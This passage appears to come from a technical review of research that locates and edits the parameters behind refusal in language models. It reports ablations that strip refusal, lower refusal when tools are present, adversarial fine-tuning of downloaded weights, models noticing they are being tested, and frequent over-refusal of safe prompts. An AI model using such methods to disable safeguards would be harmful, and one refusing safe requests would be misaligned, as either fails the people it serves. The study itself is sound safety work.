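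Wang and colleagues found the same kind of problem in their own circuit, which reached 87% of the model's performance. They couldn't try every $K$, so they tried random sets, whole groups of similar heads, and sets chosen by a greedy search to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible. The circuit passed with the random sets and the groups, but with the greedy search's sets the difference was as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

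They also tested a smaller circuit that left out several kinds of heads. It matched the whole model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence of completeness. If a carefully studied circuit of 26 heads fails the hardest version of the test, a circuit of ten thousand rows that an optimiser picked in 50 steps probably fails it too.

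### Masks that build a behaviour

The search might also create the refusal it isolates instead of finding it. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that "masking is training". They took small image networks with random weights and trained only a mask, which either kept each weight at its random value or set it to zero. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%, the best masks reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On small colour photographs in ten categories, a masked network reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% after ordinary training.

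Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave each weight a learnable score, kept the top 30% in every layer and updated the scores with a straight-through estimator, which *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* also use. A masked random network reached 73.3% accuracy, and a conventionally trained network with about the same number of weights did equally well. The result depended on the distribution of the random weights, and accuracy was 68% with a more common one.

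So a mask can make a network do something that the unmasked network had no mechanism for. This objection also applies to *SafeEvo*'s removal test, because the same optimisation produces both halves of the split, and its compliance term trains the remainder to give harmful answers. Testing on unfamiliar prompts doesn't resolve this, since trained behaviour also generalises to new prompts.

The best reply is that there are far fewer ways to choose a very sparse mask. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and their worst near 0% or 100%. They note that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when the mask keeps about half the weights. There are roughly $2^{84{,}000}$ ways to choose 10,376 of Llama's 1,048,576 MLP rows, but about $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ ways to choose the weights for the ImageNet result. *SafeEvo*'s search was also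 very short.

However, the refusal search was easier because it started from a model that could already write English, and its target was a stock reply that needn't depend on the prompt. If the data include harmless prompts, a loss that rewards agreement with the full model's predictions, such as Yu and colleagues' general objective in *SafeSeek*, makes it harder for the search to create a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

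A direct check would be to run the same search with an arbitrary target, such as answering every harmful request with a remark about the weather. If an equally small set of rows could produce that behaviour every time, the isolation result would be little evidence of how the model refuses. If the search failed, or needed far more rows, there would be much stronger evidence that a refusal circuit already existed in the model.

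### Backup components

The incomplete circuit in the toy network had a backup path that its two tests didn't reveal. Wang and colleagues found backups in a real language model when they knocked out the three heads that copy the right name to the output. The model's score fell by only 5%, although they had expected it to fail. Other heads had taken over, including some that behaved quite differently before the knockout. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and they didn't know whether it would occur in other tasks.

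Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for small sets of features that, when ablated, turned a refusal into a harmful answer, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Ablating the same number of random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and only five in Gemma.

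Many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts for which they supposedly mattered: 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating them still had an effect, although setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing. When the team left these features out of the ablation, the number of prompts that got harmful answers fell from about 600 of 861 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive features must have switched on once the others were set to zero, and helped to restore refusal.

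It's less clear that the redundant features form a second refusal mechanism. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at tokens in the fixed text around the user's request, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that begins every text. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the first token can't contain anything about the request, and a feature that switches on there can't be detecting harm.

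The redundant features could still make refusal more likely in general. When Prakash and colleagues forced these features on at the first token in Gemma, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and when they activated the features more strongly, it refused to discuss meditation. In Llama, the same intervention only produced garbled text that repeated "no". The features may be a side effect of the ablation that happens to favour refusal, rather than a spare copy of the normal mechanism.

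*SafeEvo*'s removal test in Llama rules out a fully independent second circuit on the prompts tested, but not a backup like B, which shares a component with the circuit.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for backups among pairs of neurons. They measured a refusal gap, which is the average score of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus that of words that open a helpful reply, such as "Sure". If two neurons back each other up, removing both should reduce the gap by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. For the top refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, the joint effect differed from the sum by only about 2% on average, so these neurons don't seem to compensate for one another. The test covers only pairs within the selected set, so it can't detect a backup outside it.

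The effects of removing components can also add up in a score but not in behaviour. In a smaller Qwen model, the team removed neurons involved in correcting users' false claims. Removing one neuron changed the outcome on one of 16 prompts and removing another changed two, but removing both changed five.

### The wording of a refusal

The neurons that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B raise a different problem, since a circuit could pass every causal test and still control only how a refusal begins. The team compared each neuron's activation on a harmful prompt and on a version altered to disrupt the model's recognition of the harmful keyword. The score of neuron $n$ is

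$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in activation and $c_n$ is how strongly the neuron's output favours refusal words over compliance words. A neuron needs both to respond to the change and to affect the first word of the reply.

The selected set consists of 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons, all in the last seven of its 36 layers. Ablating them reduced the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used for the search and by 57% on 200 HarmBench prompts. Ablating 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Giving the 50 selected neurons the activations they have on harmful prompts made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. By these measures, the set is necessary, sufficient and specific.

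Liu and colleagues then classified full replies to the 520 AdvBench prompts. The ablation changed the format of 80% of the replies. In 296 of them, the model warned that the act was illegal or unethical instead of giving its stock refusal, and another 96 were hedged or unclear. Only three replies gave harmful help, all with disclaimers. The neurons apparently control the refusal template, while something else keeps the model from helping. The warnings persisted even when the team ablated 500 neurons.

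Phrase matching could count many of those warnings as successful attacks. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say that the same ablation switched 12 of 14 prompts from refusal to compliance, in a test that used the 16 search prompts and replies of at most 60 tokens. The difference between 12 in 14 and 3 in 520 is too large to be chance, and probably comes mostly from what each test counted as compliance.

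The pattern doesn't hold for every model. The same method reduced the refusal gap by 39% in a Llama and a Gemma 3 model, and had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. But Herring and colleagues' ablations in Llama models also changed the wording of replies more than their harmfulness.

This objection is fairly weak against *SafeEvo*'s removal test. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies by their content and labelled about 90% of them harmful after removal, so the circuit affects more than the opening phrase. The objection is much stronger against the isolation test, because a circuit that controlled only the wording would get a perfect score.

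### Requests that come with tools

Most searches use prompts in which a user asks for text. Many deployed models can also call tools, for example to send an email or change a file. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm in several formats. The model first had an ordinary conversation. The team then added a system prompt for an AI agent, made the relevant tools visible while still asking for a reply in prose, and finally told the model to use the tools. These are refusal rates in per cent for five of the models:

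| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Refusal fell in all eight models, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Just making the tools visible caused 35% to 88% of the fall. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the team scored conversations with a judge model but scored tool replies by checking for calls to the relevant functions.

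The models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones when they had tools. A harm direction computed from conversations separated the two kinds of request in the tool setting with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it took more apparent harm to trigger a refusal in that setting. At the same position along the harm direction, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools.

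Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the two settings use the same neurons. In four late layers, they measured how much each neuron contributed to the harm direction. They picked the neurons that contributed much more in one setting than in the other and replaced their activations with the average for harmless requests. In all seven dense models, doing this to a setting's own neurons weakened its harm signal more than doing it to the other setting's neurons or to a matched random set. The same experiment with attention heads gave no consistent result.

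This is good evidence that some neurons matter more in one setting. But the selection picked the neurons that differed most, so it can't show how much the two settings share. The neuron ablations also measured the harm signal inside the model rather than refusal. We therefore don't know whether a refusal circuit found in conversation would fail to cover the tool setting.

*SafeSeek* seems to show that its safety circuit carries over to new subjects, but probably not to tool use, which the team does not appear to have tested. Removing the circuit from Llama greatly raised the attack success rate on AgentHarm, although the search for the circuit had used other prompts. The rate before removal was 7.9%, which suggests that the team presented the requests as ordinary text, because Llama 3.1 8B complied with only about 6% of AgentHarm requests in conversation and about 90% when told to use tools.

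### Controls for a completeness claim

To show that a circuit includes the decision to refuse, researchers would need to run it on both harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless ones that look dangerous. They should compare it with the full model prompt by prompt, because two systems can have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests. They would also need to judge the content of the replies, so that a warning doesn't count as compliance.

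The random sets should resemble the circuit in more than size. Rodríguez and colleagues matched their random sets to the circuit by layer and by how strongly the neurons contributed overall. This guards against mistaking a generally influential set for one specific to the behaviour.

The test prompts should include kinds of harm that the search never used. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts about suicide, about a third of the top 50 neurons were new, and the most important neuron from the general search ranked outside the top 500. Ablating the general set made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide prompts that had previously received unclear replies. A circuit that looks complete for fraud and weapons may therefore be incomplete for self-harm. The same prompts should appear in several languages, with and without tools.

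The last control deals with backups. Independent searches on the same model find circuits that only partly overlap, and the toy network shows how this could happen even if both circuits are real. One search returns E and A, another returns E and B, and each set passes the isolation and removal tests. Removing one circuit's unique rows at a time can't separate this case from noise, so researchers also need to remove both unique parts together:

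| Rows removed | If the unique rows are noise | If they back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| shared by both circuits | refusal fails | refusal fails |
| unique to the first | refusal survives | refusal survives |
| unique to the second | refusal survives | refusal survives |
| unique to either | refusal survives | refusal fails |

With real circuits, the last row needs its own random control of the same size, because removing more rows does more general damage. More than two circuits could back each other up. Researchers could look for further backups by removing only part of a circuit, searching the remaining model again, and repeating until a new search finds no more rows that matter.

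## What edits to the selected parameters achieve

Deleting parameters can make a model refuse more, but it also made Llama refuse many harmless requests. The usual way to strengthen refusal is safety training, but this ordinarily updates all the weights, which can also cause over-refusal and weaken other abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. Training only the parameters behind refusal might give the same safety with fewer side effects.

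Testing this requires two comparisons. Comparing the result with that of full training shows whether training only the selected parameters makes the model less safe. Comparing it with the result of training a random set of the same size shows whether the choice of parameters matters, because training fewer weights might do less damage regardless of which ones are trained.

### Confining an update to chosen parameters

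The simplest method masks the gradient. If $\Pi$ has a 1 for every chosen weight and a 0 for every other, each training step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,(\Pi \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The loss still depends on the whole network, so the chosen weights learn to work with the frozen ones.

To confine a LoRA update (the product of two thin matrices, $BA$) to certain rows, researchers multiply it by a diagonal matrix $M$ with a 1 for each chosen row:

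$$W' = W + MBA$$

Suppose we select only the second row, $(2, -1)$, of the gate matrix in the earlier tiny MLP. If $B$ is the column $(1, 2, 3)$ and $A$ is the row $(0.1, 0.2)$, the second row of $BA$ is $(0.2, 0.4)$. The mask discards the other two rows of $BA$, so only the selected row changes, to $(2.2, -0.6)$. For the input $(2, 1)$, the second output rises from 3 to 3.8 and the others stay the same.

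Changing only the weights selected by the mask can still affect behaviours other than the intended one. The edited row also processes harmless prompts, so even a small update can cause over-refusal.

### Training the weights with the highest ESI scores

Qi and colleagues use their ESI ranking in a method called Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET). They trained the top 1% of weights for 100 steps, with eight examples per step, on harmful prompts paired with safe replies. They used the base versions of three models. With a training set of plain refusals, the ASR on HarmBench was, in per cent:

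| Weights trained | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
| random 1% | 61.2 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| LoRA | 31.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| 1% chosen by SN-Tune | 29.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| 1% chosen by ESI (SET) | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| all | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Qi and colleagues say that SET cuts the attack success rate by over 50%. The relative reduction is at least 66% for all three models on both training sets and both benchmarks. LoRA did much worse than full training here, which suggests that its settings were poor, so full training is the better comparison.

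The exact figures need checking. The paper's text gives an ASR of 9.1% for Llama and 10.1% for the larger Qwen model, about twice the values in the table for what appears to be the same experiment. SET also trails full training by 1.2 to 1.6 points in all twelve comparisons, which is surprisingly regular for rates measured on a few hundred prompts.

SET's lead over random weights is large, but it doesn't require a special safety region. Early in training, the optimiser they used (AdamW) moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so one step on a set $S$ changes the loss by about

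$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\gamma \sum_{i \in S}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The weights with the steepest gradients therefore lower the loss fastest, whatever they normally do. If four weights have gradients of 5, 3, 1 and 1, training the top two lowers the loss by $8\gamma$ per step, and training a random pair lowers it by $5\gamma$ on average. ESI depends heavily on the gradient of a safety score, which probably resembles the gradient of the refusal loss. A run of only 100 steps favours weights that lower the loss quickly. The random set still lagged when 5% of the weights were trained instead of 1%, but it might catch up with longer training.

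The evidence on side effects is limited. Full training noticeably reduced Llama's accuracy on school maths problems, while SET left it almost unchanged. But Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on instruction-tuned models and safety gains on base models, so no single model has both results. They also report no test of over-refusal.

### SN-Tune

Zhao and colleagues train the rows and columns that are active on every harmful prompt, and set all other gradients to zero. For instruction-tuned models, they used 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful question, and went through them once. They then averaged ASR over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak attack:

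| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 7B base | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 100.0% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B base | 100.0% | 13.8% |

Each run took between two and four minutes. General ability didn't fall in the instruction-tuned models, and Llama's accuracy on maths problems rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. Fifty refusals can't have taught the model much maths, so that score probably depends on something else, such as the format of its answers.

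These results are surprising for so little training. The learning rate for the instruction-tuned models was one millionth. With an optimiser such as Adam, 50 updates at that rate would move a weight by only about 0.00005, a small fraction of a typical weight's size. The scoring method, which searches replies for keywords, may also exaggerate the change. It gave base Llama 3 an ASR of 100% on plain requests, but Yu and colleagues found that the same model explicitly refused over half of their HarmBench prompts.

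Yu and colleagues also trained the rows that SN-Tune selects, with far worse side effects. In base Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to 0, but the model refused 86.4% of XSTest's safe prompts and its maths accuracy fell from 50.3% to 31.5%. Qwen refused 42.0% of the safe prompts and Mistral 25.6%. However, they trained at 100 times the original learning rate for 16 passes through the data, so the harm they found may not apply to Zhao and colleagues' much lighter recipe.

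### Circuit-restricted weight arithmetic

A developer may want a model to refuse requests only on certain subjects, such as legal advice. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, try to do this by editing columns of the MLP down matrices, through which neurons write to the residual stream. They score the columns with an attribution method based on integrated gradients and select the top 15% or 20%, which make up under 5% of the model's weights.

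They then fine-tune two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, with the gradient masked so that only the chosen columns change. One copy learns to open its reply with a refusal and the other with an agreement. The edit is the difference between them, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.54 in the refusing copy and 0.51 in the agreeing one. With $\alpha = 2$, the edited weight is 0.56. The subtraction removes changes that both copies share, such as those caused by the subject of the prompts.

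Kasliwal and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on five subjects and included two useful controls. One applies the same arithmetic to all the down-matrix columns. The other uses the columns with the lowest scores instead of the highest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rates in per cent were as follows, with target prompts before the slash and harmless prompts after it:

| Subject | Unedited | All columns | Lowest-scored | Highest-scored |
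|---|---|---|---|---|
| crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
| sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |

For crime, restricting the edit cut over-refusal from 15.4% to 2.6% at a similar level of safety. For sexual content, editing all the columns was slightly better. The comparison may favour the restricted edit, because the team chose that edit's strength with an explicit limit on over-refusal but tuned the other methods to reach a similar refusal rate on harmful prompts.

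In Llama, editing the highest-scored columns beat editing the lowest-scored ones by an average of 20 points. Part of that gap may come from using the same $\alpha$ for both. The lowest-scored edit never caused more over-refusal than the highest-scored edit in any subject, and usually caused much less, so a stronger version might have closed the gap. In Gemma 3 4B, the average gap was under four points. Even columns chosen as the least related to refusal could add most of the refusal the team wanted. The main results include no comparison with random columns, and each result comes from one training run.

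The edits mostly preserved general ability. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1.5 points of the original in both Llama and Gemma, but the edit for sexual content cut Llama's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 65.4%.

The edits also affected subjects they weren't aimed at. After the edit for crime, Llama refused 100% of a group of prompts centred on legal advice, up from 65%, and nine of ten health prompts, up from five. The masks for different subjects overlapped by 0.57 on average, compared with about 0.11 for random sets of the same size. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. The wider effect is welcome if the aim is general safety, but a developer who wanted to restrict one subject would get a model that is also more cautious about others.

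They also merged the edits for sexual content and health in Gemma. Over-refusal fell from about 6% with either edit alone to 1.6%, which they describe as better selectivity. But refusal of sexual prompts also fell from 88.2% to 82.2%, and refusal of health prompts from 53.0% to 39.6%, so the merged edit may simply be weaker.

### Safety Circuit Alignment

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with random parameters. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, finds a refusal circuit with learned switches before safety training, then confines a LoRA update to its MLP rows. They tried it with supervised fine-tuning on refusals and with DPO on pairs of safe and harmful replies. For comparison, they trained random rows and ran ordinary LoRA on both attention and MLPs. In these results, the figure before the slash is ASR on HarmBench, and the one after it is the refusal rate on XSTest's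 safe prompts, both in per cent:

| Model and training | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Random rows | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 50.3 / 0.8 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 18.9 / 2.8 | 5.7 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 50.3 / 0.8 | 17.0 / 2.8 | 6.9 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 34.0 / 5.2 | 0.6 / 28.4 | 20.8 / 5.6 | 6.9 / 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 34.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 34.8 | 0.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 17.6 |
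| Mistral 7B Instruct, supervised | 39.6 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 7.6 | 9.4 / 5.2 | 2.5 / 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO | 39.6 / 0.8 | 16.4 / 4.8 | 37.7 / 2.0 | 7.6 / 5.6 |

With supervised fine-tuning, training the circuit improved safety more than training random rows in every model, but it was no better at avoiding over-refusal, which was slightly higher with random rows in Llama and slightly lower in the other two models. Both reduced maths accuracy less than ordinary LoRA did. The largest loss was 1.4 points with the circuit and 2.4 with random rows, compared with losses of 2.6 to 4.6 points with LoRA. So the smaller side effects seem to come mainly from training few rows, and the choice of rows mainly affects how much safety the training adds.

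With DPO, the choice of rows mattered a lot in Mistral, where training random rows barely reduced ASR. In Qwen, training random rows worked better than training the circuit. Both brought ASR to 0, but random rows caused less over-refusal (8.0% compared with 17.6%) and left maths accuracy about a point higher.

The team repeated supervised fine-tuning with four random seeds. These are the average HarmBench ASRs, with standard deviations, and the difference in percentage points:

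| Model | Circuit | Random rows | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.48 ± 3.27 | 20.28 ± 6.00 | 14.80 (11.48 to 18.55) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.32 ± 5.51 | 19.81 ± 3.43 | 8.49 (4.72 to 12.42) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.35 ± 2.44 | 12.58 ± 7.00 | 7.23 (3.77 to 10.85) |

The intervals understate how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training, because the team calculated them by resampling the 159 prompts, not the training runs. Intervals based on the variation between seeds would run from about 6 to 24 points in Llama, 0 to 17 in Qwen and −3 to 18 in Mistral. The advantage is therefore clear only in Llama, where the worst circuit run had an ASR of 8.8% and the best of 18 random runs had 11.3%.

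The appendix lists a different batch size and a separately chosen checkpoint for the Llama circuit run, so its lead may be partly due to those settings.

In Llama, supervised training of the circuit almost eliminated successful attacks on HarmBench, but it lowered ASR on XSTest's unsafe prompts only from 64.5% to 62.0%. Ordinary LoRA lowered it to 50.5%. These unsafe prompts resemble XSTest's safe ones in wording, and the circuit-trained Llama complied with most of them. Its low over-refusal therefore doesn't show that it can tell safe requests from similar unsafe ones.

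In Qwen and Mistral, supervised training of the circuit helped more on these prompts, but ordinary LoRA still did better (30.5% compared with 47.5% for the circuit in Qwen, and 40.0% compared with 51.0% in Mistral). With DPO, training the circuit worked better than LoRA in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen, LoRA lowered the attack success rate to 1.0%, compared with 36.0% for the circuit, but it also made Qwen refuse over a third of the safe prompts.

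### Whether a good edit proves a good localisation

Yu and colleagues argue that the circuit's advantage over random rows is evidence that the circuit plays a role in refusal. If training the circuit's rows improves refusal more than training other rows, they reason, then refusal probably happens in the circuit's rows.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar inference for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They estimated how much each layer of a language model contributed to recalling a fact, then edited the fact at different layers. The estimates did not predict which layer was best to edit.

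The toy network shows how this could happen with refusal. Neurons A and B trigger refusal, and C handles grammar. Training could teach C to also respond to harmful requests and add its output to that of A and B. This would strengthen refusal through a neuron that originally played no part in it. A large network has many places where an edit can influence the reply.

The random-set results make a successful edit weaker evidence that the selected parameters are the right ones. Averaged over the four seeds, training random rows reduced ASR by about 60% to 80% as much as training the circuit did, depending on the model. If Yu and colleagues had tested only a random set, they could have mistaken its success for evidence that they had found the refusal circuit. Only the additional reduction from training the circuit instead of random rows can count as evidence about location.

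That margin suggests that the search found something useful, at least in Llama. But these rows may not be the ones that normally produce refusal. The search selected rows that make written refusals from the LLM-LAT dataset likely, and supervised training then used refusals from the same dataset, so the selected rows should be quick to train on them. With DPO, which used other data, the circuit clearly beat random rows on ASR in Llama and Mistral but not in Qwen.

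Yu and colleagues' removal results also don't directly apply to the circuits they trained in Qwen and Mistral, because the circuits they removed to test for necessity were larger. The removed circuit had 9,972 rows in Qwen, compared with 3,594 in the trained one, and 7,677 in Mistral, compared with 5,724.

Parameters that refusal depends on are not necessarily good ones to train. Zhao and colleagues found that zeroing the rows SN-Tune selects raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's ASR from 19.0% to 82.8%, while zeroing random rows raised it only to 21.9%, so refusal clearly depends on the selected rows. But heavy training of rows selected in the same way made the base model refuse most safe prompts. A stricter test would remove each of many equal-sized sets in turn, measure how much refusal falls, and check whether the sets with the largest effects are also the best ones to train.

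### Effects on evaluation awareness and resistance to attack

Parameters chosen for one behaviour can also affect refusal. Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, sometimes remark that a prompt looks like a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activations differ between these remarks and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed each of those neurons at its average activation outside the remarks.

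Fixing 5,000 neurons nearly eliminated remarks about being tested in the reasoning model QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. In QwQ-32B, larger interventions also reduced refusal. This doesn't necessarily show that the model refuses less when it no longer thinks it is being tested, because refusal also fell on questions for which it made no such remarks with or without the intervention. With 30,000 neurons fixed, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for matched random neurons.

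The output weights of the selected neurons partly point along refusal directions. To measure the effect of this, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but left the refusal part of the output unchanged. If $o$ is an MLP's normal output, $\Delta$ the change caused by the intervention and $\hat r$ the refusal direction, the new output is

$$u = o + (I - \hat r\hat r^\top)\Delta$$

If the intervention changes the output by $(-3, 2)$ and refusal is the first coordinate, removing the refusal component leaves a change of $(0, 2)$. The remarks stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusal returned (48% to 57%). The disappearance of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the loss, and possibly none. The rest may come from the model being aware of the test without saying so, or from other internal changes.

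When a safety test suppresses evaluation awareness to see how a model would behave in ordinary use, some of the drop in refusal would be a side effect of the edit. Training that strengthens refusal through the same neurons might also change how often a model remarks on being tested, though the experiment didn't test this. Ordinary accuracy tests would be unlikely to detect such a change.

Limiting safety training to a few parameters could also make refusal easier to attack. *SafeNeuron* (2026), which proposes a different method from SN-Tune, argues that safety training is fragile partly because it depends on a small set of internal units. Training only 1% of the weights might increase that dependence. Researchers could test this by removing the trained rows from a model after Safety Circuit Alignment, removing the same rows from a model after ordinary LoRA, and comparing how much refusal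 remains in each.

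## Whether protecting these parameters preserves safety during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could protect it by freezing those weights while fine-tuning the rest of the model on a new task. The developer could also fine-tune all the weights and then restore the safety-related ones to their original values.

Whether freezing these parameters can preserve safety depends partly on who does the fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a customer trains a model on, say, medical questions and weakens refusal by accident. In adversarial fine-tuning, someone trains on harmful examples to remove refusal. A customer with an ordinary task has no reason to unfreeze the parameters. An adversary who submits data to a developer's fine-tuning service can't unfreeze them, because the developer runs the training. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can train the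 frozen parameters too.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

The best results for protection come from Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), a method by Qi and colleagues. It uses their ESI scores, which estimate how strongly each weight affects the safety of a model's replies. SPA trains the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and freezes the other 90%.

They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on three harmless tasks: sorting news stories by topic, answering medical questions and solving school maths problems. Each run used 4,000 examples, or 2,000 examples twice for the medical questions. With four examples per update, that makes 1,000 updates. For comparison, the team trained a random 10% of the weights and 10% chosen by RSN-Tune, a relative of SN-Tune. They measured ASR on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests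 disguised with jailbreak tactics. The table gives the rise in ASR, in percentage points, across the nine combinations of model and task:

| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| lowest 10% by ESI (SPA) | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 7.7 to 9.9 | 13.6 to 15.6 |
| random 10% | 8.8 to 11.4 | 15.3 to 17.8 |

SPA did not reduce task performance compared with random selection. Llama's maths accuracy, for example, rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with SPA and to 77.8% with random selection.

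The random control makes this good evidence that the choice of weights matters in ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's claim that SPA keeps the loss of safety within 1% roughly fits the HarmBench results, but the loss on WildJailbreak was nearly 2 points. One of HarmBench's 400 prompts is worth 0.25 points, so the smallest rise, 0.1 points, must be an average over several runs or an error. Qi and colleagues don't compare SPA with training all the weights, so we don't know how much safety an unprotected model would have lost, or whether it would have learned the tasks better.

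According to the paper's appendix, RSN-Tune trained safety-related parameters on the new task. This should have damaged safety the most, but it did slightly less damage than training random weights. Either the parameters RSN-Tune selects have little to do with safety in these models, or the description of the baseline is wrong.

First-order scores such as ESI assume that the effects of changing separate weights add up, so changing many weights with tiny effects should do little harm. SPA's results fit that assumption. But the scores use gradients computed before fine-tuning, and those gradients change as the weights move. A weight that was harmless to train at first may not be harmless 1,000 updates later.

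Qi and colleagues didn't test SPA with harmful training data. In an 8-billion-parameter model, SPA leaves 800 million weights (10%) free to change. The same team made base models much safer by training only 1% of their weights, so training 10% could well be enough to make a model unsafe.

### Freezing layers and repairing neurons

Other methods protect larger units. Li, Yao and colleagues proposed freezing the safety layers they had found in the middle of the network. Li and Kim (2024) made a similar proposal based on their Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, which is that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. If a few units determine that choice, freezing them should preserve the behaviour.

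Freezing layers is easy, but a developer first has to know where the safety layers end, and the later audit found that this boundary depended on the test prompts. Freezing also leaves the other layers trainable, so if layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 are frozen, fine-tuning can still change the input they receive from earlier layers and how later layers use their output.

NLSR, the LoRA-based method from the same audit, repairs a model after fine-tuning. It compares the fine-tuned model with a reference version trained to be especially safe, and replaces the safety-critical neurons that differ most. This doesn't restrict what the model can learn during training. But which neurons it replaces can depend heavily on the safety data, since NLSR's regions in Mistral 7B barely overlapped across datasets. The replacement neurons also have to work with other weights that fine-tuning has changed. And repair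 doesn't protect against an adversary with a private copy of the model, who would skip it.

### SafeSeek's circuit tuning

Yu and colleagues report a smaller benefit in *SafeSeek*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset for making replies more helpful, and compared their Safety Circuit Tuning with ordinary LoRA. These are the percentages of harmless replies to AdvBench prompts, followed by accuracy on school maths problems:

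| Model | Measure | Before tuning | Ordinary LoRA | Circuit tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | harmless replies | 94.5 | 89.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | maths accuracy | 72.5 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | harmless replies | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | maths accuracy | – | 82.6 | 83.8 |

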